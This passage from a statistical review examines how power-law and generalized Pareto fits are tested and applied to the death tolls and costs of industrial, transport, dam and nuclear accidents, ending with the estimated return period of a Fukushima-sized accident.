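The refitting matters because a curve fitted to a dataset lies closer to it than a curve fixed in advance. In Corral and Deluca's example with 1,000 simulated values, the textbook formula, which ignores this, gives a p-value of 0.22, while simulation with refitting gives 0.06. If the threshold also came from the data, the computer should choose it again for each artificial dataset.

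The KS distance for the ten losses is 0.10. Only about one in ten samples of this size from a true power law would have a distance above 0.30, so the fit passes the test easily.

Passing the goodness-of-fit test means little here, because with so few losses almost any smooth heavy-tailed curve would pass too. Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and tested how well a power law fit each one. Samples of up to about 100 values typically passed, whichever distribution they came from. A high p-value in a small sample can therefore mean only that there was too little data to detect a misfit.

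The test is also weak at the far end of the tail, which matters most for large disasters. The largest of ten losses accounts for only a tenth of the survival function, so even if the fitted curve made a loss of 6,000 practically impossible, the gap there would be at most 0.10.

### Comparing the power law with other curves

A likelihood-ratio test compares two curves by how probable they make the observed losses. For each loss, the analyst takes the logarithm of its probability density under the first curve and subtracts the logarithm of its density under the second. The sum of these differences is positive if the first curve fits better. Because the sum fluctuates by chance, Clauset and colleagues estimate its standard deviation from the scatter of the individual differences, and they favor one curve only if the sum is too far from zero to attribute to chance.

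The ten losses are about two million times as probable under the power law as under the best-fitting exponential. The p-value for this difference in fit is about 0.001, but it relies on an approximation that is rough for such a small sample.

The lognormal is much harder to rule out. The losses are only about 2.5 times as probable under the power law as under a lognormal with its median at the threshold, a difference that chance could easily produce (p is about 0.4). But the two distributions already differ by a factor of about five in the probability of a loss a thousand times the threshold. A lognormal with a much lower median and a very wide spread would fit even better, because it is nearly a power law over this range.

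The same difficulty arises with real data. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 datasets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test, but the team found the power law truly convincing only for the word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out the lognormal for just one dataset, the sizes of files downloaded from the web.

Of the 24 data sets, the closest to a record of technological disasters is a list of 211 electrical blackouts in the United States between 1984 and 2002. Clauset's rule put the threshold at 230,000 customers affected, which left 59 blackouts, and the fitted exponent was 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.62, but the comparison with other distributions couldn't rule out even an exponential.

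Truncated power laws have either an upper limit or an exponential cut-off that makes the curve drop faster at large sizes. They include the plain power law as a special case, so they always fit at least as well, and comparing the two requires a slightly different method. Clauset and colleagues use a modified likelihood-ratio test, while Corral and Deluca use the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter.

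Fitting an upper limit to the tail always puts it at the largest event on record. For the ten losses, the limit would be 6,000 and α would drop from 0.62 to 0.53. The version with no limit scores slightly better on the Akaike criterion. An analyst cannot infer the largest physically possible loss from either result and has to work it out from the hazard itself.

### The generalized Pareto method

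Extreme value theory offers a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. It describes the excess over the threshold, y = x − u, for events above the threshold:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, it ends at a finite size. The plain power law is the special case σ = ξu.

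The justification is a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this curve, whatever the distribution's shape at small sizes. The analyst therefore doesn't need to assume that the tail is heavy.

The generalized Pareto fit also depends less on how compilers measure losses. Suppose they added 20 million dollars to each of the ten losses, perhaps for the cost of an official inquiry, and raised the threshold to 40 million. The simple formula's estimate of α would rise from 0.62 to 0.82. The generalized Pareto estimate of ξ wouldn't change, because it uses only the excesses over the threshold. In the Padua rainfall data, Belzile and Davison found that the 100-year rainfalls predicted by the simple formula grew as the threshold was lowered, whereas the generalized Pareto predictions stayed nearly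 constant.

The generalized Pareto method gives a less precise estimate than the simple formula. In large samples, its standard error for ξ is (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for the simple formula. When ξ is 1, the standard error is twice as large, so the method needs four times as many events to match the simple formula's precision. It is preferable when the record is fairly long or when it is unclear whether the tail is heavy. For a few dozen accidents with an obviously heavy tail, the simple formula is probably the better choice if its estimate is stable across thresholds.

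One popular check on the method is to plot the average excess against the threshold, which should give a straight line. It works only if the mean is finite, so it is no use for the costs of nuclear accidents if their exponent is about 0.55.

The theorem also doesn't settle the choice between a power law and a lognormal. A lognormal tail has a ξ of zero in the limit, but it converges so slowly that a wide lognormal usually gives a clearly positive ξ over any range covered by a disaster record. Belzile and Davison describe similarly slow convergence for the normal distribution, where fits to real samples give a negative ξ although the limit is zero.

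### Changes over time

All these methods assume that the events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Technologies change, so an analyst should test for shifts in frequency and severity separately. A test on total yearly losses could miss both shifts if, as with nuclear power, one raises losses and the other lowers them.

Analysts usually estimate frequency by counting the events whose inflation-adjusted losses exceed a fixed threshold and dividing by exposure. Suppose a technology had 30 such accidents in its first 3,000 plant-years and 15 in the next 3,000. If the true rate were constant, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence of a decline.

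For severity, the analyst fits α to each period and divides the difference by

√(α₁²/n₁ + α₂²/n₂)

A result above about 2 or below about -2 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose the exponent was 0.9 for the 30 early accidents and 0.6 for the 15 later ones. The result is 1.3, which could easily be chance. But if the change were real, accidents at least a thousand times the threshold size would make up about eight times as large a share of all accidents as before. A sample this small can miss even a serious change in the tail, so finding no significant change is only weak evidence that the tail has stayed the same.

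It is safer to choose the date of the split for a reason outside the data, such as a new regulation, than to test every possible year and keep the one with the smallest p-value. Wheatley and Sornette warn that picking the smallest p-value from a long series of tests will often lead to rejecting a true hypothesis. Their warning concerns outlier tests on different subsets of a sample, but it applies equally to the choice of year.

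Events that cluster in time provide less information than the same number of independent events. The traditional remedy in extreme value theory is to keep only the largest event in each cluster.

### Pooling different technologies

Short records tempt analysts to combine technologies, and this can distort the tail in either direction.

Pooling accidents from different technologies can make light tails look like a heavy one. Suppose losses from each of three technologies follow an exponential distribution. The first causes 90% of accidents, with an average loss of 10 million dollars, the second causes 9%, with an average of 100 million, and the third causes 1%, with an average of 1 billion. In the pooled record, 42% of accidents cost more than 10 million, 4.2% more than 100 million, and 0.37% more than 1 billion. This looks like a power law with α = 1, although none of the technologies has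 one. About one accident in 2 million costs more than 10 billion, whereas extrapolating the power law would give about one in 2,700.

Pooling can also hide a heavy tail. Suppose 90% of accidents above the threshold come from a technology with α = 2 and 10% from one with α = 0.5. A maximum likelihood fit to a large pooled sample gives an α of about 1.5, because most of the accidents come from the first technology. But almost all of the very large accidents come from the second, so the true share of accidents more than a thousand times the threshold is about 130 times the pooled estimate.

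Earthquakes may be a real example of the effect of pooling. A single power law is enough for earthquakes in California, but *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* finds that earthquakes worldwide require a double power law, with different exponents for smaller and larger events. The worldwide catalogue combines many kinds of fault, although a physical limit on rupture size could also explain the change in exponent.

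An analyst can test for the problem by fitting each technology separately and combining only those with similar exponents, but the smaller samples make each estimate less precise. Splitting 100 accidents into five groups of 20 raises the standard error from 10% of α to 22% in each group, so technologies with quite different tails may still have similar estimated exponents.

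## Death tolls of industrial, transport and dam disasters

Exponents fitted to death tolls for one technology at a time range from about 0.4 to almost 3. Of the accidents above any given size, more than a third are also above ten times that size at the low end of this range, compared with about one in 800 at the high end. Part of the range reflects real differences between hazards, but much of it comes from gaps in the records and the choice of threshold.

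### Industrial accidents

Trujillo (2016), in *Industrial Accidents*, fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.931 to the death tolls of 85 accidents worldwide between 1917 and 2011 that each killed at least 20 people. The median toll was 40 and the mean was 147. The deadliest accident was Bhopal, with 3,787 deaths by Trujillo's count.

The 1.931 has to be a density exponent, because the exponent in Trujillo's formula for the survival function is 1 − 1.931, which makes α 0.931. The median also fits this value. Under a power law the median is 2^(1/α) times the threshold, and here it is exactly twice the threshold, so α must be close to 1. With α = 1.931, the median would be only about 29. Trujillo also expects one in a thousand of these accidents to kill at least 30,000 people, which is about right for α = 0.93. With α = 1.931, the one-in-a-thousand accident would kill only about 700.

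The standard error for 85 accidents is about 0.10, so the fit can't show whether the mean is infinite. The data are also probably incomplete near the threshold. The source list includes only accidents that caused at least 25 deaths, 125 injuries, or 10,000 people evacuated or cut off from water, so accidents with 20 to 24 deaths appear only if they met one of the other criteria. Missing accidents in this range would make the tail look heavier than it is. Trujillo checked the fit with a KS test but gives no p-value and doesn't try a lognormal.

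Trujillo also refitted the curve without the ten deadliest accidents, found that it still predicted them very well, and concluded that disasters like Bhopal were foreseeable. This tests the curve's shape but isn't a forecast, because the ten accidents happened during the same period as the other 75. Deleting the top ten of 85 values and refitting by maximum likelihood would typically raise α from 0.93 to about 1.3, and the new curve would then underestimate how often accidents as deadly as the deleted ones occur. A fair refit has to take into account that ten larger accidents happened. Trujillo doesn't report the refitted exponent or say how the refit accounted for the deleted accidents.

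An older list allows a rough check of α. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, compiled 293 accidents between 1945 and 1986 in which hazardous materials killed at least 5 people. The average toll was 51, which is the mean of a power law with a threshold of 5 and an α of about 1.1. The ten worst accidents caused 63% of the deaths, which implies an α of about 1.2. Both estimates may be somewhat too high, because a sample from a heavy tail usually understates the true mean. Both are still near 1, despite the different list, lower threshold and shorter period.

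Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, get a similar result from EM-DAT's miscellaneous accidents, a category that includes fires and collapses in public buildings and is separate from industrial and transport accidents. For accidents between 1900 and 2013 with more than 100 deaths, their maximum likelihood estimate of α is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.12. The category has 1,062 events with an average of 59 deaths, so the number above the threshold must be much smaller. They don't report a goodness-of-fit test or results for other thresholds.

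The industrial exponent may also have changed over time. António Lopes and José Tenreiro Machado studied EM-DAT's industrial accidents from 1903 to 2012 and reported a marked rise in the exponent in the later years. In a follow-up, *Entropy Analysis of Industrial Accident Data Series* (2015), they found that the early data need a double power law, with different exponents for smaller and larger accidents, while a single power law fits the later data better.

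Better reporting of small accidents would raise the exponent even if the hazard stayed the same, so a higher exponent does not by itself show that industry got better at preventing the worst accidents. Small accidents missing from the early records would also flatten the lower part of the early curve, which could explain the double power law.

Safety rules can change the exponent too. In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed that an accident ten times as severe should be at least ten times less likely, which requires an α of at least 1. Trujillo argues that industry falls short of this, but the estimated α of 0.93 is within one standard error of 1. Trujillo also suggests keeping towns away from dangerous plants, and requiring accidents with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. If engineers met that requirement, α would move towards 2.

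### Workplace accidents in China

Zhou, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Size–Frequency Distribution Characteristic of Fatalities Due to Workplace Accidents and Industry Dependency*, analysed about ten years of fatal accidents in four Chinese industries. Their exponents are 1.55 for coal mining, 2.16 for hazardous chemicals, 2.15 for transport and 2.92 for construction. These are exponents of the survival function, so they need no conversion. Each is the average of yearly estimates, and fitting all years together gives almost the same values.

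Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences to the typical accident in each industry. Gas explosions in coal mines kill many people at once, while construction workers mostly die one at a time, from falls or falling objects. Of 4,756 construction accidents, only five killed ten or more people.

The team used Poisson regression on cumulative counts. For each size, they counted the accidents with at least that many deaths, then fitted a line on log-log axes, treating each count as a separate observation with Poisson scatter. The counts overlap, as they do in the older straight-line method, so the stated errors are too small. The difference is modest here. For coal, the pooled error is 0.028, compared with 0.039 from α/√n.

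Poisson regression avoids one fault of least squares by giving little weight to the data point for the few largest accidents. But it gives most of the weight to accidents with one, two or three deaths, so the exponent mainly describes those. This matters a lot for coal, because the slope changes with the number of deaths. The record has 1,554 accidents with at least one death, 405 with at least two, 55 with at least ten, and 3 with at least 30. The slope is about 1.9 between one and two deaths, 1.2 between two and ten, and 2.6 between ten and 30. A maximum likelihood fit to the same counts gives an α of about 1 with a threshold of two deaths, but about 2 with a threshold of ten. The published exponent of 1.55 lies between these two values.

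The steep drop at the end might reflect the limited number of miners within reach of one explosion. It could also be partly chance, since only three accidents killed 30 or more.

The transport record must be missing most single-death crashes. Fatal road crashes usually kill one person, but the record contains 437 accidents with exactly one death and 660 with exactly two. Zhou and colleagues therefore start the fit at three deaths, but accidents with three or four deaths may also be underreported, in which case the true exponent is above 2.15.

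Large accidents can also be missing from the records. In August 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed more than 160 people, but the hazardous-chemicals record for that year has no accident with 20 or more deaths. Adding Tianjin would hardly change the published exponent, because it would be one accident among 885 above the threshold. But the fitted curve gives only about a 6% chance of an accident that deadly in the decade. For chemical accidents with ten or more deaths, maximum likelihood gives an α of about 1.5, and adding Tianjin would lower it to between 1.3 and 1.4. With only about 20 accidents, the standard error is 0.3 to 0.4, so α could well be close to Trujillo's 0.93.

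Zhou and colleagues treat a falling exponent as a warning that safety is getting worse. In coal mining, the exponent rose from 1.34 in 2013 to 1.89 in 2022 while accidents with ten or more deaths fell from 13 to 2, so the exponent and the raw counts agree. For construction, they describe a slight decline in the exponent and warn of deteriorating safety, but their yearly estimates rise from 2.65 in 2012 to 3.00 in 2019.

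They also argue that preventing small accidents will reduce the number of large ones. That would follow if the exponent stayed fixed, but there is no reason to expect that when small and large accidents have different causes. Safety harnesses would prevent many of the falls that kill one worker but would do little about collapses that kill ten.

### Road, rail, sea and air

Safety engineers often plot the frequency of accidents with N or more deaths against N on log-log axes. They call this plot an F-N curve and estimate α from its slope.

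*A Normal Distribution-Based Methodology for Analysis of Fatal Accidents* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies such curves to accidents involving trucks and trains carrying hazardous materials. The worldwide data cover 1,932 accidents between 1931 and 2004, of which 242 were fatal. For accidents with at least one death, the paper estimates α at 0.77 for road and 0.75 for rail. An earlier least-squares fit to the same road data gave 0.81.

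Ren and colleagues estimate α in an unusual way. For each death toll N, they divide the logarithm of the cumulative share by the logarithm of N, which gives the slope of a line from the start of the curve to that point. They then average these slopes and present a band of two standard deviations as having 96% reliability. Because the slopes come from overlapping counts, the band shows how much the slope varies along the curve, not the uncertainty in α.

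In the same data, the exponent is about 1.1 for both the European Union and a group of rich countries that includes the United States and Japan, but only 0.43 for the rest of the world. Resources for the Future found a similar pattern, with an average of 16 deaths per accident in the United States and Canada, 31 in Europe and the Soviet Union, and 124 elsewhere. Weaker emergency services and crowded roadsides could explain these differences. But the institute's list has only 83 accidents for all other countries, compared with 124 for the United States and Canada alone. Compilers probably missed many smaller accidents in poorer countries, so 0.43 is likely too low.

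Estimates of α for China differ even for the same hazard in overlapping years. Ren and colleagues report that α for hazardous materials accidents on Chinese roads rose from 1.24 in 2000–2008 to 1.69 in 2013–2017, and conclude that severity has fallen. *The Situation of Hazardous Materials Accidents during Road Transportation in China*, which covers 2013 to 2019, gives 1.01 by least squares.

Neither estimate is convincing. With 217 fatal accidents, an α of 1.69 predicts about 0.4 accidents with 40 or more deaths, but the data of Ren and colleagues contain two, with 40 and 58 deaths. They regard these as fluctuations and prefer their average slope to the best-fitting line, although those two accidents matter most to anyone interested in disasters. The later study's formula overestimates the share of fatal accidents that kill six or more people, giving 16% when only 4.4% of the study's 222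 fatal accidents did so.

A power law clearly fails to fit the death tolls of air crashes. Das and Dey (2016), in *Analyzing fatal accidents in aviation using extreme value theory*, took 15,187 fatal accidents between 1982 and 2014 from the database of the US National Transportation Safety Board. A threshold of 24 deaths leaves 127 accidents. Fitting a power law to these by maximum likelihood gives an α of 0.83, similar to the industrial estimates, but goodness-of-fit tests reject it, with p-values below 0.001. The fitted power law also implies about six accidents with 1,000 or more deaths over those 33 years, and there were none.

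The generalized Pareto distribution fits much better, with a ξ of −0.186 and a scale of 93.4, so the tail ends at

24 + 93.4/0.186 ≈ 526 deaths

On this curve, Das and Dey expect a crash with at least 273 deaths once in ten years and one with at least 338 once in 50 years.

A limit of about this size makes sense, because a crash mostly kills people on board and the largest airliners carry several hundred. But the exact figure is not reliable, because it changes with the threshold. The fitted limit is 466 with a threshold of 35 deaths, 506 with a threshold of 50, and almost 1,900 with a threshold of 15, which fits less well. An accident can also kill more people than one aircraft carries if it involves a second aircraft or people on the ground. The collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977, before the data begin, killed 583 people.

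The estimates also depend on which crashes are included. Huesler and Strobl (2023), in *Predicting the Number of Fatalities in Extreme Civil Aviation Accidents*, looked only at civil aircraft in the United States and estimated that an accident with 18 to 20 deaths happens about every two years. Das and Dey's curve gives 237 deaths for an accident that happens every five years. The difference in return periods is far too small to explain this gap.

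Ships can carry more people than aircraft, and their official capacity is a poor guide to how many are aboard. The Philippine ferry *Doña Paz* was licensed to carry about 1,500 passengers, but more than 4,000 people died when it sank in 1987. A single exponent may not describe accidents at sea. According to Ren and colleagues, the F-N curve for ships carrying hazardous materials has a hump rather than being straight.

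Fatal train accidents have become rare in Britain, but there is no evidence that their severity has changed. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, found no fatal collisions, derailments or overruns in 2019, for the twelfth calendar year in a row. The estimated frequency fell from 0.20 a year in 2017 to 0.17 in 2019. For 2017, Evans estimated 0.81 deaths a year, or about four per accident. Years without such accidents can lower the estimated frequency, but they provide no new data on the number of deaths per accident.

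### Dams

Most dam failures kill nobody. According to the National Performance of Dams Program's *Life Safety Consequences of Dam Failures in the U.S*, only about 4% of American failures have caused deaths. The toll depends on the size of the reservoir, the depth and speed of the flood, how many people are in its path at that hour, and whether they can reach safe ground. The population downstream sets the upper limit on deaths for each dam, which can range from zero to hundreds of thousands.

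Published F-N curves for dams are rare. When the dam-safety researcher Martin McCann set out to produce an updated one, he noted that the last might date from 1978. Any such curve calls for caution, partly because estimates of the death toll from the Banqiao dam failure range from 26,000 to 230,000.

The University of Waterloo's *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures* estimates that 394 to 608 large reservoirs failed worldwide from 1965 to 2020, killing about 40,100 people, or 66 to 102 per failure. If that total includes Banqiao, it must use one of the lower estimates of the deaths there, since the estimate of 171,000 is about four times the total. If it uses the official figure of 26,000, Banqiao accounts for 65% of the deaths, and the other failures killed an average of 23 to 36 people each. Replacing 26,000 with 171,000 would raise the average for all failures to between 304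 and 470.

Comparisons with other energy sources are just as sensitive to how Banqiao is counted. Business Insider's *California's dam crisis highlights the surprisingly deadly history of hydroelectric power* uses one of the highest tolls for Banqiao and gives 54.7 deaths per 10 terawatt-hours of hydroelectricity, dozens of times the figure without Banqiao.

The Banqiao dam failure has less influence on the exponent. Six other well-known dam failures of the 1970s killed 11, 39, 40, 125, 238 and, at Machchu-2 in India, at least 1,800 people.

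| Toll used for Banqiao | α, threshold of 10 deaths | Average toll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 0.44 | 376 |
| 26,000 | 0.32 | about 4,000 |
| 230,000 | 0.29 | about 33,000 |

These exponents are unreliable because a handful of famous disasters is a biased sample and the standard error is nearly 0.2. In the comparison, however, α changes by less than its standard error while the average grows almost 90-fold. Given a complete record of the smaller failures, an analyst could therefore estimate the exponent for dams without resolving the dispute over Banqiao, but expected deaths per failure would remain very uncertain.

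### Comparing the exponents

The table shows the threshold and the number of accidents at or above it wherever the source allows it.

| Accidents and source | Period | Threshold, deaths | Accidents | Method | α | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial, worldwide (Trujillo) | 1917–2011 | 20 | 85 | Power-law fit | 0.93 | Gaps between 20 and 24 deaths |
| Miscellaneous, EM-DAT (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1900–2013 | Over 100 | 1,062 before threshold | Maximum likelihood | 0.81 | No goodness-of-fit test |
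| Coal mining, China (Zhou and colleagues) | 2013–2022 | 1 | 1,554 | Poisson regression | 1.55 | Curve isn't straight |
| Hazardous chemicals, China (Zhou and colleagues) | 2013–2022 | 2 | 885 | Poisson regression | 2.16 | Tianjin missing |
| Transport, China (Zhou and colleagues) | 2013–2022 | 3 | 1,798 | Poisson regression | 2.15 | Small accidents missing |
| Construction, China (Zhou and colleagues) | 2012–2019 | 1 | 4,756 | Poisson regression | 2.92 | Only five accidents with 10 or more deaths |
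| Hazardous materials by road and rail, worldwide (Ren and colleagues) | 1931–2004 | 1 | 242 | Average slope | 0.77 road, 0.75 rail | Uneven reporting between countries |
| Hazardous materials by road, China (Ren and colleagues) | 2013–2017 | 1 | 217 | Average slope | 1.69 | Underpredicts the largest accidents |
| Aviation (Das and Dey) | 1982–2014 | 24 | 127 | Generalized Pareto | None, as the tail ends near 526 deaths | Limit varies with threshold |
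| Dams | | | | | No reliable estimate | Few F-N curves, disputed toll for Banqiao |

The exponents above 2 all come from Chinese workplace records that start at one to three deaths, and the fits give most of their weight to very small accidents. The estimates near 1 or below mostly come from worldwide lists of larger accidents, some with thousands of deaths. The difference in α is therefore partly due to accident size. For hazardous chemicals, much of the difference disappears when the threshold rises to ten deaths.

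Some of the difference is probably real, and the most likely explanation seems to be the number of people within reach of an accident. A fall from scaffolding threatens one worker or a few, but a gas cloud or a flood can reach a town, and towns vary enormously in size. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti list density exponents of 1.8 to 2.2 for city populations, so α is between 0.8 and 1.2. If the fraction of nearby people killed by an accident doesn't depend on the size of the town, death tolls will have about the same exponent as populations. α would then be near 1 even if the physical accidents varied little in size. None of these studies tests this idea, but it would explain why industrial disasters have such a heavy tail while air crashes, with a few hundred people on board, have a tail that ends.

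A single exponent for "technology" is therefore hard to defend. With Trujillo's 0.93, about 1 in 600 accidents above the threshold would be at least a thousand times the threshold size, while with the construction exponent of 2.92 it would be about 1 in 600 million. An average of the two exponents would fit neither hazard. For a technology whose accidents can spread beyond the site, an α of around 1 is a more reasonable starting point than 2 or 3, but only up to the number of people that one accident can reach.

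## Costs of nuclear accidents and how often the largest recur

Several teams have fitted power laws to the costs of nuclear accidents, and every main estimate of α lies between about 0.5 and 0.8. The mean cost is therefore infinite in all of these fits unless the analyst sets an upper limit. Estimates of how often the largest accidents recur vary much more, from about once in 75 years to less than once in 500 years for an accident as costly as Fukushima.

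### Three fits to one list

In *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, Hofert and Wüthrich (2013) used data on 102 accidents between 1957 and 2011, 61 of which cost more than $20 million. Their log-log plot bends at about $150 million, so they also fitted the 19 losses above that point separately. This second fit gave a higher exponent, which they used for the tail in their final model.

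| Study | Accidents fitted | Threshold | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sornette and colleagues | The larger ones among 99 | $30 million | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Hofert and Wüthrich, all large losses | 61 | $20 million | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Hofert and Wüthrich, largest losses | 19 | $150 million | 0.79 ± 0.19 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2015 preprint | 59, all after 1980 | $20 million | 0.55 |

The exponents are close enough that chance could explain the differences. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because all three teams worked at ETH Zurich and built on versions of Sovacool's list.

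The studies also differ on the cost of Fukushima, the largest loss in Hofert and Wüthrich's data. Hofert and Wüthrich used an early estimate of 28 billion dollars, while the preprint uses 166 billion. Replacing their figure with the higher one among their 19 largest losses would lower α from 0.79 to about 0.73.

Wheatley and colleagues published the preprint as a journal article in 2017 under the same title. They still put α at 0.5 to 0.6, but their cost estimates had changed. The combined cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima rose from about 2.5 times the total for all the other accidents to nearly five times. The team's 2016 summary still used 166 billion dollars for Fukushima, so they had probably raised Chernobyl from 32 billion to more than 200 billion.

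### How often accidents happen

Hofert and Wüthrich estimated 0.0036 accidents costing more than 20 million dollars per reactor-year since 1970, and 0.0028 since 1988. They tried a model in which the rate declines steadily, but found no decline after 1988 and settled on a constant rate of 0.0029.

In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues first fitted a steady decline in the accident rate of about 5% a year since 1970. Separate curves for the years before and after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 fit better. Neither curve has a significant slope, so the rate seems to have dropped in a single step, from a fitted value of about 0.010 per reactor-year just before Chernobyl to 0.004 just after.

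For 2014 the preprint recommends a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor-year, or one every 330 to 500 reactor-years. That range is below the average from 1990 on, which was 0.0034 with a standard error of 0.0006. The 2016 summary uses 0.0025 to 0.0035, and the 2017 article uses about 0.003.

Safety reforms after Chernobyl are a plausible cause of the drop in the accident rate, but changes in reporting may have contributed. Hofert and Wüthrich noticed unusually many American accidents in the years after Three Mile Island and suspected that the industry was reporting more than before. That would inflate the recorded rate before 1986 and make the later fall look larger than it was.

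### Whether the tail became heavier

The two ETH papers that Sornette co-wrote reach different conclusions about whether the severity of accidents changed over time. In one, Sornette and colleagues compared the costs of accidents before Three Mile Island, between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and after Chernobyl, and found no significant difference between the three distributions. In the other, a preprint, the median cost falls from 283 million dollars before 1980 to 77 million afterwards, while the tail changes from roughly exponential to a power law with α = 0.55. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the two periods gives a p-value of 0.015.

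The difference in sample size probably explains most of the disagreement. Sornette and colleagues give an average of 0.55 accidents a year before Three Mile Island, or about a dozen in 22 years, which is hardly enough to reveal a change in the tail. The preprint has 44 accidents from before 1980, counting only those above the threshold. Many of the costliest of these happened at military or experimental sites, so the early and later groups also differ in the kind of facility.

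Because the KS test is weak in the tail, the p-value of 0.015 is mainly evidence that the median changed. The evidence about the tail comes from very few accidents. Of the preprint's 15 costliest, 11 happened before 1980, but the top three (Fukushima, Chernobyl and Tsuruga in Japan) are all among the four that happened later. If cost were unrelated to date within the 15, the top three would all be among those four only about 0.9% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the list.

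The result also depends on which costs are counted. In Wheatley and colleagues' 2018 figures, the third and fourth costliest accidents, Three Mile Island and Browns Ferry, date from before 1980. Tsuruga, which cost 15.5 billion dollars in the preprint, is not among the events above 10 billion. With these figures, the tail before 1980 no longer looks light.

Billion-dollar accidents became rarer per reactor-year, even if the tail did become heavier. Three of the 11 early accidents on the preprint's list happened at power plants, in roughly 2,000 reactor-years. The four later ones happened in about 13,900 reactor-years, so the rate fell by a factor of about five. In their 2016 summary, Wheatley and colleagues write that nuclear accidents are "decreasing in frequency, but increasing in severity". Severity is increasing in the sense that a larger share of accidents become extremely costly, but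 this doesn't mean that a typical reactor has become more likely to have a billion-dollar accident.

### The compound Poisson model

Hofert and Wüthrich forecast losses with the compound Poisson model, a standard tool in insurance, as does the preprint. The model assumes that the number of accidents in a year follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events with a known average rate. The average is λv, where λ is the rate per reactor-year and v is the number of reactors. Each accident's cost is drawn at random from the fitted tail, and the year's loss is the sum of these costs.

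The preprint counts 388 reactors, excluding the Japanese ones shut down after Fukushima. At λ = 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, there are on average 1.16 accidents a year above 20 million dollars, and about 31% of years have none.

Accidents above any higher cost x also follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of λv·P(X ≥ x) a year. The probability of at least one such accident in t years is

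1 − exp(−λvt·P(X ≥ x))

The preprint gives this probability as the exponential alone, which is the probability that no such accident occurs. This error does not affect the preprint's return periods.

The model assumes that accidents neither trigger one another nor come in waves. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the waiting times between them follow an exponential distribution. Pazsit and Avdic (2026), in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, found such waiting times in both the ETH Zurich database and a separate database of radiological incidents. Hofert and Wüthrich found slightly more variation in the yearly counts than a Poisson distribution predicts, but traced it to the American accidents.

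Pazsit and Avdic are more cautious about severity and conclude only that it "may follow a power law". They believe theirs is the first study of scaling laws in such events, although the preprint had already fitted power laws to both costs and released radioactivity. Their keywords include INES, and if they measure severity by INES level, they can't test the far tail because the scale has a maximum. Their study therefore supports the compound Poisson model's account of frequency better than its account of severity.

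### How often a Fukushima recurs

The preprint's best-known forecast uses a two-part tail, with α equal to 0.55 for costs up to $1.1 billion and 0.4 above that, which makes the top of the tail even heavier. Wheatley and colleagues added the second part to allow for dragon-kings, Sornette's term for extreme events that an additional mechanism makes larger than the rest of the distribution would predict. Five of the 59 accidents after 1980 cost more than $1.1 billion.

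The return period takes three steps:

- Accidents above $20 million: 0.003 × 388 = 1.16 a year.
- Accidents above $1.1 billion: 1.16 × 5/59 = 0.099 a year.
- Accidents above $166 billion: 0.099 × (166,000/1,100)^−0.4 = 0.013 a year.

An accident at least as costly as Fukushima therefore has a probability of about 1.3% a year, or a return period of 75 years. The same calculation gives a return period of about 40 years for an accident at least as costly as Chernobyl (32 billion dollars in the preprint) and 15 years for one at least as costly as Three Mile Island.

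A single power law combines the last two steps, giving a yearly frequency of 1.16 × (166,000/20)^−0.55, or 0.8%, and a return period of about 123 years.

Instead of these return periods, the abstracts give the time within which an accident has a 50% chance of happening, which is the return period multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69). A return period of 75 years corresponds to a 50% chance within about 52 years, which the preprint rounds to 50. The 2016 summary and the 2017 article both give a 50% chance every 60 to 150 years.

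| Model | Yearly frequency | Return period | 50% chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-part tail, λ = 0.003 | 1.3% | 75 years | 52 years |
| Single power law, λ = 0.003 | 0.8% | 123 years | 85 years |
| Single power law, λ = 0.002 | 0.5% | 184 years | 128 years |
| 2016 summary and 2017 article | 0.5–1.2% | 87–216 years | 60–150 years |

The preprint's headline forecast of 50 years is thus more pessimistic than anything in the later range. The 2016 summary is slightly inconsistent, because it also gives a 1% yearly chance of losses of at least 332 billion dollars, a figure from the preprint's two-part tail. Under that tail, losses at least half as large would have a yearly chance of about 1.3%, and the cumulative chance would again reach 50% after about 50 years, outside the summary's own range. The 332 billion figure was probably carried over from the preprint when the rest was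 revised.

For a loss of 166 billion dollars and their 443 reactors, Hofert and Wüthrich's final model gives a much longer return period of about 540 years, or just under 400 if Fukushima enters their data at the higher cost. Using their exponent for all 61 losses, 0.56, would shorten it to about 126 years. The choice of threshold thus changes the return period about fourfold, although the two exponents are statistically hard to tell apart.

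Sampling error in α is just as important. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the upper exponent at 0.4, with a standard error as large as 0.19 because the estimate uses only five accidents. Changing the exponent by one standard error in either direction changes the return period from 75 years to 29 or 196. For the single power law, the range is about 64 to 235 years. The preprint includes a warning of "tremendous estimation uncertainty", but people who cite the 50-year figure rarely repeat the warning.

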